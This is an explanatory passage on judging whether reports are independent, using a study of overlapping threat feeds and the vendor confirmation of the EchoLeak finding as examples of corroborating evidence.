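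Dates don't always show which source copied the other. In the study by Li and colleagues, 93% of the addresses in one small feed also appeared in a much larger one. The large feed listed 88% of the shared addresses first, so it probably didn't copy those from the small feed. The small feed may not have copied all of them either, since both may have collected some independently. Shared mistakes, identical screenshots and the same unusual figure are better signs of a common origin.

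A later report counts as new evidence if its publisher has checked the claim. Microsoft's confirmation of EchoLeak added evidence to Aim's account, but news articles that quoted both did not. The bank could justify turning off uploads with one such confirmation, but not with any number of copied reports.
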